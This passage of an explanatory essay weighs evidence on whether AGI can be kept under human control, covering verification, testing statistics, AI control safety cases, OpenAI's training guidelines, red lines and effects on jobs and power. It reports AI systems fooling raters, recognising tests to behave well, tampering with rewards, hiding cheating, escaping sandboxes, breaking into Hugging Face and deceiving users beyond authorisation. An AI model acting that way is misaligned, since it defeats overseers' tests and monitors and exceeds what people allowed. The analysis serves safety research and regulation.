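All these results apply to a machine that is already trying to serve human preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls building such a machine a difficult open problem, and the companies' language models are not built as assistance games. After training a model to predict text, developers usually improve it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate its answers and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell also co-authored, points out that this training rewards answers that fool the raters and gives the model little reason to stay unsure about what users want or to ask them.

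Assistance games have been slow to replace this method because they are hard to compute. The machine has to plan for every goal the person might have, and for how the person will respond to each of its actions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation exponentially, but researchers were still studying games with only a few goals.

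Laidlaw and colleagues went much further, with a game based on Minecraft that has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from blocks, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. Their program, AssistanceZero, uses one neural network to predict the goal and the person's next actions, then searches for useful moves, much as game-playing programs do. In tests with a simulated person, it built about 27 per cent of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158. A carefully tuned standard learning algorithm built at most 7 per cent.

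The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. In a separate study, human players rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant.

This experiment answers part of Belrose's complaint that assistance games are irrelevant to modern deep learning. But the players could only move, place blocks and break them, so it tested helpfulness and not whether a capable machine would let people switch it off. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a way to train language models by the same method, but it is much easier to score how well a building matches a house plan than how well a machine meets a person's wishes in general.

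### Proving that a system is safe

A developer could also leave the machine's motives alone and prove that its actions stay within limits. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose co-authors include Russell, Tegmark and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, describe a family of such methods with three components:

- **The world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
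- **The safety specification** defines mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- **The verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

One of the simpler examples Dalrymple and colleagues give is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The specification would list the forbidden sequences, the model would describe the machine, and the proof would cover every possible order, including ones no tester would think of. The proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list, or tampering with the hardware unless the model allowed for it. They note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips.

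People can rely on a proof from an AI they don't trust, because they need to trust only the program that checks it. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but a few hundred lines of code can check it. Testing doesn't give the same assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with standardised tests at 2, automated attempts to fool the system at 4, and strong guarantees at 8 and above.

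The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. A system with a proof of safety over *n* steps is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million, this is 99.9 per cent over a thousand steps but only 37 per cent over a million. The true figure could be higher, since not every error in the model leads to harm. But to guarantee Russell's limit of one in 100 million over a year in which the system takes a million steps, ε would have to be about one in 100 trillion. Engineers might conceivably achieve that with a model of a circuit, but nobody knows how to do it with a model that includes people.

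Even a perfect theory of physics would not settle whether a new molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a range of things people might do and proving the system safe for all of them. The developer then doesn't have to predict exactly what anyone will do, but the wider the range, the fewer useful actions the developer can prove safe.

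Writing the specification may be even harder. A collision between two robots is fairly easy to define, but a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice needs a definition of harm. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and how. An easier substitute, such as a list of banned topics, may fail once a powerful system searches for ways to satisfy it.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer several replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. The model can include its own uncertainty. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and theirs are at least explicit. And if an AI can plan well enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This last reply is weaker than it looks, because the AI's model might be a neural network that nobody can read. Developers might also have to build one AGI to prove another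 safe, since Dalrymple and colleagues concede that an accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an AGI.

### Whether containment is impossible in principle

A well-known argument from computer science says that no verifier could ever be good enough. Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, ask whether anyone could write a program that reads any other program and always answers correctly whether running it would harm people. They show that nobody could:

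1. Suppose that such a harm-checker exists.
2. Take any program P, and write a new program that runs P in a sealed simulation and then, if P finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm only if P finishes, so the harm-checker's verdict also reveals whether P finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out for every P.
5. So the harm-checker cannot exist.

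The proof is sound, but it rules out only a checker that is right about *every* program. A program that prints one word and stops, for example, will clearly run no further. Designers can choose to write programs that come with proofs, and a regulator can refuse any program without one. Such a regulator will turn away some harmless programs, but it never has to solve Turing's problem. The theorem has no bearing on the real difficulty, which is whether people can verify any program with the abilities of an AGI.

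*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains a narrower impossibility result, about machines that maximise a single reward. If such a machine can either switch off, which earns nothing from then on, or tamper with its reward so that it permanently earns more than twice the previous maximum, it will tamper. No single reward function can make such a machine meet all five standard requirements for accepting correction in every situation of this type. The proposed solution is to give the machine several rewards in strict order of priority, so that it considers its task only after satisfying the safety rewards. Someone still has to define those safety rewards correctly, so Carey's problem of programming errors remains.

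### What researchers have verified so far

In 2023 Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed extracting the algorithms a neural network has learned, rewriting them as ordinary code and proving that the code meets the requirements (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) illustrates the limits of this idea. A physicist who works out how to steer a rocket can usually write the method as a program, but can't write down how they recognise their own mother. If much of an AGI's ability couldn't be written down either, the verified version would be a good deal less capable than the original.

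The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a large attempt at this kind of work, the Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple was its director when it changed course in November 2025. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that advanced AI had progressed so quickly that ARIA would no longer invest in specialised AI systems to use the programme's tools. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop a general-purpose Safeguarded AI workflow. The programme now concentrates on an open-source toolkit, which ARIA hopes fleets of AI agents will use to produce formally verified software and other products at unprecedented speed. ARIA has also moved the programme's applications towards cybersecurity.

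This is a sensible use of AI systems that are getting better at mathematics, and verified software would make it harder for a rogue system to break into other computers. But securing the computers around an AGI does not prove that people could control the AGI itself.

Work on learned world models is at an earlier stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites programs that learn a model of their environment whose error can be measured, and others that can improve their behaviour with a guarantee that it won't get worse. It proposes, as a goal for the next generation of AI, models that a machine can both learn and formally check.

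### An AI that only predicts

Bengio wants to avoid the problem of a machine's goals by building a machine without any. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit developing what he calls Scientist AI, as Booth (2025) reports in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*. Scientist AI would explain the world and estimate how likely statements are to be true, but would have no preference about what happens. LawZero argues that a machine can understand the world to any depth without wanting it to turn out a particular way.

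Ordinary language models are a poor starting point because they imitate people, who sometimes lie. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio proposes rewriting the training data so that verified facts have a different form from mere claims. A user could then ask how likely a statement is to be true, and not just what a person would say about it. Bengio argues that such a system might withhold what it knows but would not lie. He also argues that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals by accident, because such predictors are a tiny fraction of all possible ones.

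That last argument depends on how training searches the possible programs. Almost any kind of useful program is rare among them, yet training finds useful ones. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, therefore give a formal argument about the training itself. They warn that a system trained for the effects of its outputs may acquire goals that nobody specified. For instance, a forecaster rewarded for being right could learn to predict a bank run whenever its prediction would start one. Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that developers can make a system honest by changing the training objective, without inventing a wholly new kind of AI.

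Bengio has great confidence in the approach, and Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reports that the research has made him more optimistic by "a big margin". LawZero is more cautious about the formal result, saying that it concerns only the risk that the predictor itself develops hidden goals, relies on assumptions, and does not by itself cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

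One planned use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. The guardrail needs a definition of harm, just as a safety specification does. It also gives a capable agent a reason to look for actions that the Scientist AI wrongly rates as safe. And if the Scientist AI can withhold its estimate, the guardrail has to treat a missing estimate as a reason to block, which would make the agent less useful.

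By mid-2026 LawZero had a formal argument and a research programme, but it still described the guardrail as something it expected to build. Even a perfect predictor would be dangerous in some people's hands. Its owner could repeatedly ask it which action was most likely to achieve some aim and have another program carry out each answer. Together, the predictor and the program would be an agent pursuing whatever aim the owner chose.

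## Judging the evidence that a particular system is under control

Nobody can yet prove that people would keep control of an AGI, so a regulator who applied the control condition today would have to rely on evidence, most of which comes from tests.

### How much a clean test record shows

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and that the trials are independent, meaning that one result doesn't change the odds of the next. The chance of seeing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean trials, a tester can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any *p* that would make such a record less than 5 per cent likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of

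*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below one in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below Russell's limit of one in 100 million would take 300 million trials without a failure, or about 474 million with one failure.

Russell's limit applies to a year, so each trial has to be a full year of the system operating in the world. A company with a popular chatbot could collect 300 million conversations quite quickly, but such shorter trials can replace year-long ones only if the tester knows how many chances of disaster a year contains. If there are a million, the limit for each is one in 100 trillion, the same as for errors in a world model, and showing that the system meets it takes 300 trillion clean trials.

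Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA worked through this problem for aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). To show that a program fails no more than once in a billion hours, testers would have to run it for three billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli pointed out that testers can't avoid this by having separate teams write several versions of the program and letting the versions vote. Independent versions would rarely fail together, but confirming their independence at such low failure rates would take the same impossible amount of testing.

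Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar result that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who starts with no view about a program's failure rate and watches it run for a time *t*₀ without failing should put the probability that it runs for a further time *t* without failing at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After ten years without failure, the chance of another ten is one half. To put the chance of failure next year at one in 100 million, the observer would need about 100 million years without failure.

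Someone with good reason to trust a system's design can claim more confidence in it than the tests alone justify. Aviation regulators accept software on that basis, by examining how engineers specified, wrote and checked it. AI developers have much less evidence of this kind, because training produces a network that nobody designed in detail.

### Why trials of an AI are not independent

The 3/*n* rule assumes that tests resemble later use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that when staff began using a model trained for long tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then wrote new evaluations and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited use. It takes this as support for its policy of gradual release. It is also a case in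 which a model passed its developer's tests and then failed in ways those tests didn't cover.

Running more copies of a model adds little evidence that it is under control. Every copy has the same weights, so an unusual situation that makes one copy misbehave will probably affect the others too. A million clean trials that don't include that situation provide no evidence of how the model would behave in it.

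A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The researchers trained models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction, before acting. In tests of OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, but awareness of being evaluated rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent in one run. When the researchers altered the models' written reasoning, a model that believed it was in a test was less likely to act covertly. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models learning to spot the test.

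If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the tests it doesn't recognise count as evidence. If it recognises 20.6 per cent of tests, the number of trials needed rises modestly from 300 million to 378 million. At 99 per cent it rises to 30 billion, and at 100 per cent no number of trials is enough.

The true situation is probably worse than this calculation suggests. Researchers can count only the cases in which a model reveals that it has recognised a test. The tests that matter most for control may also be the easiest to recognise, because a chance to seize the developer's servers looks more staged than a request to fix a spreadsheet.

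The problem remains. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. A threshold is a sensible precaution, but a low measured rate could mean either that the model rarely recognises tests or that it rarely mentions doing so.

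### Whether anyone can safely test a capable planner

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argue that for some systems this problem has no solution. Their article *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), published in *Science*, concerns long-term planning agents, which are AI systems that choose actions for their effects over a long period. The argument runs roughly as follows:

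1. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises its long-run reward has reason to take control of that reward and to stop people from interfering.
2. To learn whether it would do so, testers must give it an opportunity, either a real one or an imitation.
3. A real opportunity is dangerous, because the agent may take it.
4. If the opportunity is an imitation, a capable agent may notice, and behave well until it finds a real one.
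5. So a test of such an agent is either unsafe or uninformative.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

The fourth step needs the most scrutiny. Testers don't need to fool the agent completely, because an agent that is unsure might take the opportunity and reveal itself. If it would gain as much from a real opportunity as it would lose by being caught in a test, it should act whenever it thinks the opportunity is more likely to be real than not. Testers could exploit this by making imitations very realistic, for example by replaying tasks from actual use. But an agent that can wait, as a long-term planner can, will hold out for better odds.

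Some people doubt that today's training produces such planners. In a 2026 interview published by 80,000 Hours, Tom Reed put an argument from Rohin Shah to the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, Shah's former colleague at DeepMind. Shah argued that developers will mostly train models on tasks lasting a week or perhaps a month, and that models won't learn to take over the world because that strategy isn't workable in that time. Irving called this "a completely wrong argument".

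There is good reason to doubt Shah's conclusion as a guarantee, because a model can learn a general habit on short tasks, such as getting round whatever blocks its way, and carry it into longer ones. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on a test, and nobody had trained them to conquer anything. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, note that the break-in followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not aim to take over fully and did not see people as obstacles.

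Testers can partly avoid the dilemma by testing the barriers around a system instead of its motives. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, considers a model that might smuggle out its developer's data. A red team, a group of testers playing the attacker, makes the model try its best to do this. The test doesn't depend on whether the model would have tried on its own, so the model gains nothing by pretending to be well behaved.

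A model could gain by pretending to be weak, so a red team's result is reliable only if the team draws out the model's full ability. This gets harder as models become more capable than the people testing them. Cohen and colleagues are therefore right about tests of motive on a system that can recognise any test, but they don't rule out useful evidence about weaker systems or about the barriers that contain them.

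### A safety case worked through

A developer can combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, the structured argument that Carlsmith asks for. Feakins, Habli and Morgan define a safety case in terms of deployment in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea to development, including training. The wider definition suits Russell's condition better, since some systems may be dangerous before release.

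In a hypothetical case, a developer claims that its model will not break into another company's computers during a training run. The developer splits the claim into three parts and tests each one.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Upper limit on failure |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely tries | 3,000 test tasks, no attempts | 1 in 1,000 tasks |
| If it tries, the sandbox holds | 300 red-team attacks, none successful | 1 in 100 attempts |
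| If it gets out, monitors stop it before it does harm | 60 staged escapes, all stopped | 1 in 20 escapes |

(A sandbox is a sealed computing environment.) Multiplying the three limits gives at most one break-in per two million tasks. The developer showed this with 3,360 trials, whereas a direct test would have needed six million tasks without a break-in. Confidence in the combined result is slightly lower, because each limit holds with 95 per cent confidence but all three together hold with perhaps as little as 85 per cent.

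A failure rate that is tiny for a single task can be unacceptable for a whole training run. A large run might include ten million tasks, and at a rate of one break-in per two million tasks, the developer could expect up to five break-ins.

The first sub-claim is the weakest, even though it has the most trials behind it. If the model knew that the 3,000 tasks were tests, the results are no evidence of what it does when it thinks nobody is checking. A cautious reviewer would assume that it might try to break in on every task, which would raise the limit to one break-in per 2,000 tasks, or up to 5,000 over the run.

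The other two links are weaker than they look if they tend to fail together. If the same trick gets the model out of the sandbox and hides it from the monitors, the monitors add no protection, and both fail once in 100 attempts instead of once in 2,000. Bowkis and colleagues' warning about tests with shared blind spots also applies to safeguards.

The figures also don't cover the possibility that the model could persuade an employee to open the connection, and the case doesn't mention employees. A reviewer has to ask what the list leaves out as well as whether each item is true.

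### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody fully anticipates.

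The technical guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring, which correspond closely to the three rows of the example:

- **Alignment.** Developers should check training tasks for ways to cheat, and penalise models that exploit them. The automated graders that award marks should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model marked on its reasoning could learn to make it look innocent.
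- **Containment.** Developers should attack their own sandboxes using partly trained versions of the model, and check every service the model could reach.
- **Monitoring.** A live system should flag harmful actions, alert someone on call and pause the run automatically before harm occurs. Developers should keep the agents' records in storage that nobody can later alter.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The run would stop if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert within a set time. The managers' performance reviews would take account of the safety case and any incident.

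Live monitoring is difficult because harmful actions are rare. Suppose one action in a million is harmful, and a monitor catches 99 per cent of harmful actions but also flags one in 1,000 harmless ones. Over 100 million actions, it would catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 100,000 false alarms. Training would make little progress if every alarm paused the run, but staff who learn to dismiss alarms will probably dismiss some of the 99 real ones.

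In lectures he published with Wiblin, Christiano argues that models penalized for cheating sometimes respond by cheating more cleverly, and that none of the proposed remedies is reliable yet. A fall in detected cheating may therefore mean that the model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better, and the safety case has to show which.

The guidelines are also narrow. According to the Indian Express, they cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks they would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed them fully, but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He wants developers to record an incident whenever a model tries something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. That would be useful because, in the worked example, counting only successful break-ins would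 hide the evidence that bears most directly on the first sub-claim.

OpenAI's later explanation of its own practice, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), puts little weight on that sub-claim. It accepts that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes with no live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Alignment becomes more important once a model is in use, because the model then needs wider access to do its work. So the case that the system is under control depends more on evidence of alignment, the least certain evidence, when the model has more access.

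Much also depends on whether people can follow what a model is doing, which OpenAI calls monitorability. In its example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. At the end of November the company proposed making reliable monitoring the first threshold that developers must meet before building more powerful systems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity could help compare two models' capabilities, but a developer would need separate evidence that anyone can monitor them.

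### Red lines as a minimum

Russell's red lines are simpler to judge than a safety case, because each names something that a system must never do. Russell told the Senate in December 2023 that systems must not replicate themselves, break into other computers, defame people or divulge classified information that bears on national security. If a system crosses one of these lines, its provider should shut it down at once, withdraw it from the market and possibly pay a fine. Every copy of an open-source system would have to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator switch it off.

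The red lines are only a minimum. A single crossing shows that a system fails the requirement, but a long record without one supports only the upper bound on the rate of crossings given by the 3/*n* rule. By this standard, the agents that broke into Hugging Face failed, whatever their other test results.

Russell asks developers for proofs that a system won't cross the lines, which are easier to provide for some lines than for others. A developer can define copying model weights to an outside computer fairly precisely, and might prove that a particular network connection makes it impossible. Defamation depends on whether a statement about a person is false, which a proof about the software can't settle. A model also can't always detect whether a document is classified. A regulator who demanded proof on all three would in effect ban general-purpose chatbots, including ones that pose no threat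 to human control.

Russell expects another benefit, which is that developers would have to do more research on making their systems predictable. This is plausible if developers can meet the rule with effort, but if they can't, they have more reason to fight it than to do the research. The lines against self-replication and cyberattack are the useful ones for the control condition, and a regulator could adopt them without the others.

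A system could also stay within every line and still contribute to a loss of control. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises Irving's view that a superintelligent AI would need four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuading people to act for it, concealing its thoughts, and coordinating with other agents. He says concealment is increasingly common in the most capable models, and all four skills are close to abilities that companies deliberately train. Russell's examples cover hacking, but a ban on persuasion or planning would rule out much of what people use AI for.

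### Developers grading themselves

At present, the company that builds a system also decides whether the evidence about it is good enough. In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage human efforts, and rated the risk that the models' own misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a catastrophe as "very low, but not completely negligible". Such a rating can summarise careful work, and publishing the reasoning lets others criticise it. But a reader can't compare "very low" with Russell's limit of one in 100 million, because it could mean one in 1,000, which is far above the limit, or one in a million, which is much closer.

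OpenAI requires one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it is released to customers. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Christiano, who sits on that committee, says publicly that the available remedies can't be relied on. The reviews have also had consequences. Mowshowitz recounts that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it deceived users more than its predecessor did and went beyond what they had authorised.

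That decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can find faults and that the company sometimes acts on them, but it doesn't show that the models OpenAI releases are safe. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* objects that OpenAI has never published the standard it applies. It also calls the company's condition for resuming work circular. That condition was that OpenAI had specified safeguards that "would meet a Critical standard". Outsiders would learn nothing about the system even if a company followed such a process perfectly.

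The critic proposes that companies publish their criteria before deciding whether to release a model. This would take little effort and would make it harder for them to adjust the standard to fit a model that is ready for release. Outside reviewers would also need the raw test results, including failed attempts, because a developer that runs 20 evaluations and reports only the best five can make an unsafe system look safe.

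### Whether the evidence will come in time

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay in TIME, Irving (2026) doubts that even good evidence will settle the main disagreements soon enough. Irving, who was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute after working at OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. He expects what people do over the next two to ten years to determine the outcome, and argues for pausing development now.

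Like Hubinger's 10 per cent, the figure is not a measurement. Irving says it reflects several fundamental debates that remain open, but open debates alone don't imply even odds.

His argument about timing doesn't depend on the number. Reed writes in a summary of the interview that the companies' alignment plans might work, but that all the evidence for them comes from models still below human level in important respects. If the decisive evidence can come only from systems already more capable than people, a government that waits for proof of danger will act too late. That supports putting the burden of proof on developers, as Russell does.

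A regulator who demanded direct evidence about superintelligence before allowing any further development would never receive it. Carlsmith's rule is more realistic. It applies again at each new level of capability and requires evidence only about the next step.

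## Judging whether the effects on society would be positive

An AGI that stayed fully under control might still do a great deal of harm. It could take over most paid work and give whoever commanded it enormous power over everyone else, and people who left their thinking to it could lose the ability to manage without it. The societal condition is meant to address harms like these, which proof of control would not rule out. In a February 2026 Hindustan Times interview, *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*, Russell asks how people could keep power forever over machines more capable than themselves, and what purpose human life would have if they did.

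Solving the control problem could make the concentration of power worse. Governments have always depended on soldiers, police officers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. A dictator with an obedient AGI would need far fewer of them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that AI systems under reliable control would not challenge authority or build power bases of their own, which makes them attractive to a government that values control above all.

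### Enfeeblement and the end of paid work

Russell told NDTV that a slow handover to machines would end in "cognitive enfeeblement", his term for the loss of people's mental abilities. In *TI pioneer*, an interview with the Estonian outlet ERR, he says that children lose the ability to think independently alarmingly fast when they hand demanding tasks to a machine. He adds that a good AI tutor would motivate pupils instead of giving them answers, so the technology's effect on children's abilities could depend on its design.

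Society can lose some skills without much harm. Most people, for example, are worse at long division than their grandparents were. But losing a skill is dangerous when people need it to check the machine or to take over from it in an emergency. American aviation regulators recognised this problem with autopilots and in 2013 urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often.

Russell is equally pessimistic about jobs. Mint reports that in November 2026 he called it a "fallacy" to say that new jobs will replace the old ones. New jobs have always done so before, but he sees no clear "third sector" in which people could still earn a living once machines do both physical and mental work. He expects AI to do the "so-called new jobs" too, according to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*. ČT24's *Rizika AI vůči lidstvu jsou jasná, ale rozhoduje tlak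 investorů* reports his 2025 warning that some countries were already studying scenarios with about 80 per cent unemployment.

Economists usually answer the worry about lost jobs with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if machines did everything better than people, the number of machines would be limited, so it could still make sense to use them where their advantage was greatest and hire people for the rest. People may therefore keep their jobs, but the principle doesn't prevent their wages from falling. If a machine can do an hour of someone's work for 50 cents, no employer will pay that person much more than 50 cents for it.

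### What has happened to jobs so far

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP to follow employment at a fixed set of American firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Employment rose by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, so there is no sign of widespread job losses at these firms.

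Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse, with employment falling by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and growing by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The falls were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to do tasks in place of workers.

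Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. SIEPR, another Stanford institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young people in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, so AI can hardly explain the start of the decline. In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found in 2025 that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or working hours. However, the American gap kept widening long after interest rates, the main rival explanation, had peaked.

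These figures can't show what AGI would do to employment, because present systems still need people for much of the work. They are more informative about enfeeblement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that experienced workers did well in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. If firms stop hiring beginners, fewer people will get that practice, and in twenty years few may be able to check an AI's work.

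### Six good futures

Russell has tried to find out what a good outcome would look like. In April 2020 he and Charles-Edouard Bouée, both members of the World Economic Forum's Global AI Council, launched a project called Positive AI Economic Futures. More than 150 people took part in its workshops and interviews, including the economists Daron Acemoglu and Anna Salomons and the science-fiction writers Ken Liu and Madeline Ashby. *6 positive AI visions for the future of work* (Russell and Susskind, 2021) describes the results. Daniel Susskind, an Oxford economist, led the report with Russell. The table pairs each future with the main obstacle given for it in *Positive AI Economic Futures* (Catenacci, 2022).

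| Future | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| The economy is ten times larger and countries share the gains widely | A few billionaires could own all the significant assets |
| Large companies build AI that benefits people, without holding too much power | Digital markets tend to concentrate wealth and power |
| People retrain and move into new occupations | Those most likely to lose their jobs are often the worst placed to find others |
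| Society limits automation and favours tools that assist workers | Present taxes favour automation |
| Machines do the dangerous and boring work, and jobs become more fulfilling | Employers could use AI to watch workers and set harsher targets |
| People live on a basic income and find meaning in unpaid activities | Some may find a life without work meaningless |

The participants disagreed about whether people should go on working. One camp welcomed freedom from paid work and usually supported a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The other saw that payment as an admission of failure, because it assumes most people will have nothing of economic value to offer. This second camp expected people to earn a living from services such as therapy and tutoring, which customers may prefer to get from a human. Russell and Susskind think education and research need a radical change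 of direction whichever camp is right. They found no consensus on which future to aim for, and they call none of the six futures unambiguously achievable or desirable.

Some of the futures also exclude one another. A society can't limit automation to protect jobs and also automate nearly everything so that nobody needs a job. If 150 invited experts could not agree on a good outcome, a regulator can't reasonably require developers to show that AGI will produce one. The regulator could still require that people keep the power to choose among these futures and to change their minds later.

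### How people could lose the power to choose

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose this power even if no AI system ever disobeyed anyone. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, buy things and protest, and partly because nothing works without human labour. AI could remove the second reason, and that would weaken the first:

1. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper and faster, and companies that refuse lose business to those that don't.
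2. Wages, which have made up about 60 per cent of American national income for a century, shrink. People have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what people want.
3. Governments collect more of their taxes from AI and less from workers, and have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them.
4. AI takes over police and military work, so protests and refusals to obey lose their force.
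5. Companies use their growing wealth to win laws and public opinion over to further automation.

In Mint's *Leading AI expert warns future systems could replace nearly every job*, Russell illustrates the first step with a board that tells its chief executive to hand all decisions to an AI or be fired, because competitors with AI chief executives are doing better.

Culture would also lose a safeguard. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but one that AI systems could spread by themselves would not need human followers to survive.

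As evidence for the third step, Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, whose governments live on oil or similar income, tax their citizens little, and tend to be less accountable to them. Norway is an exception. It was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it has remained one. Pensioners in many countries also have considerable political influence without working. Both cases suggest that strong institutions can protect people who contribute little to the economy, although in both cases the government still needs other people's work.

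Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, describe a similar outcome as one of six kinds of harm that AI could do to a whole society. They classify the harms by who is responsible:

1. Many developers cause the harm together, and nobody in particular is accountable.
2. A system has a much bigger effect than its creators expected.
3. A system that its creators hoped would do a lot of good does harm instead.
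4. The creators foresee the harm and allow it, for example to make a profit.
5. Criminals use AI to do harm.
6. Governments use AI to do harm, in war or in law enforcement.

Testing one system at a time does little to prevent harm that many developers cause together. In Critch and Russell's main example, software takes over management at one company after another. Automated firms in materials, construction, transport and manufacturing prefer to deal with each other because it is quicker, until they form a "production web" that can run without people. Hindustan Times' *AI sparks hope, fear across fields* reports that the economist Joseph Stiglitz asked in November 2026 who would buy what AI produces if it destroys jobs. In the production web, the buyers are other automated companies. By the time people realise that these companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, people depend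 on the companies too heavily to stop them.

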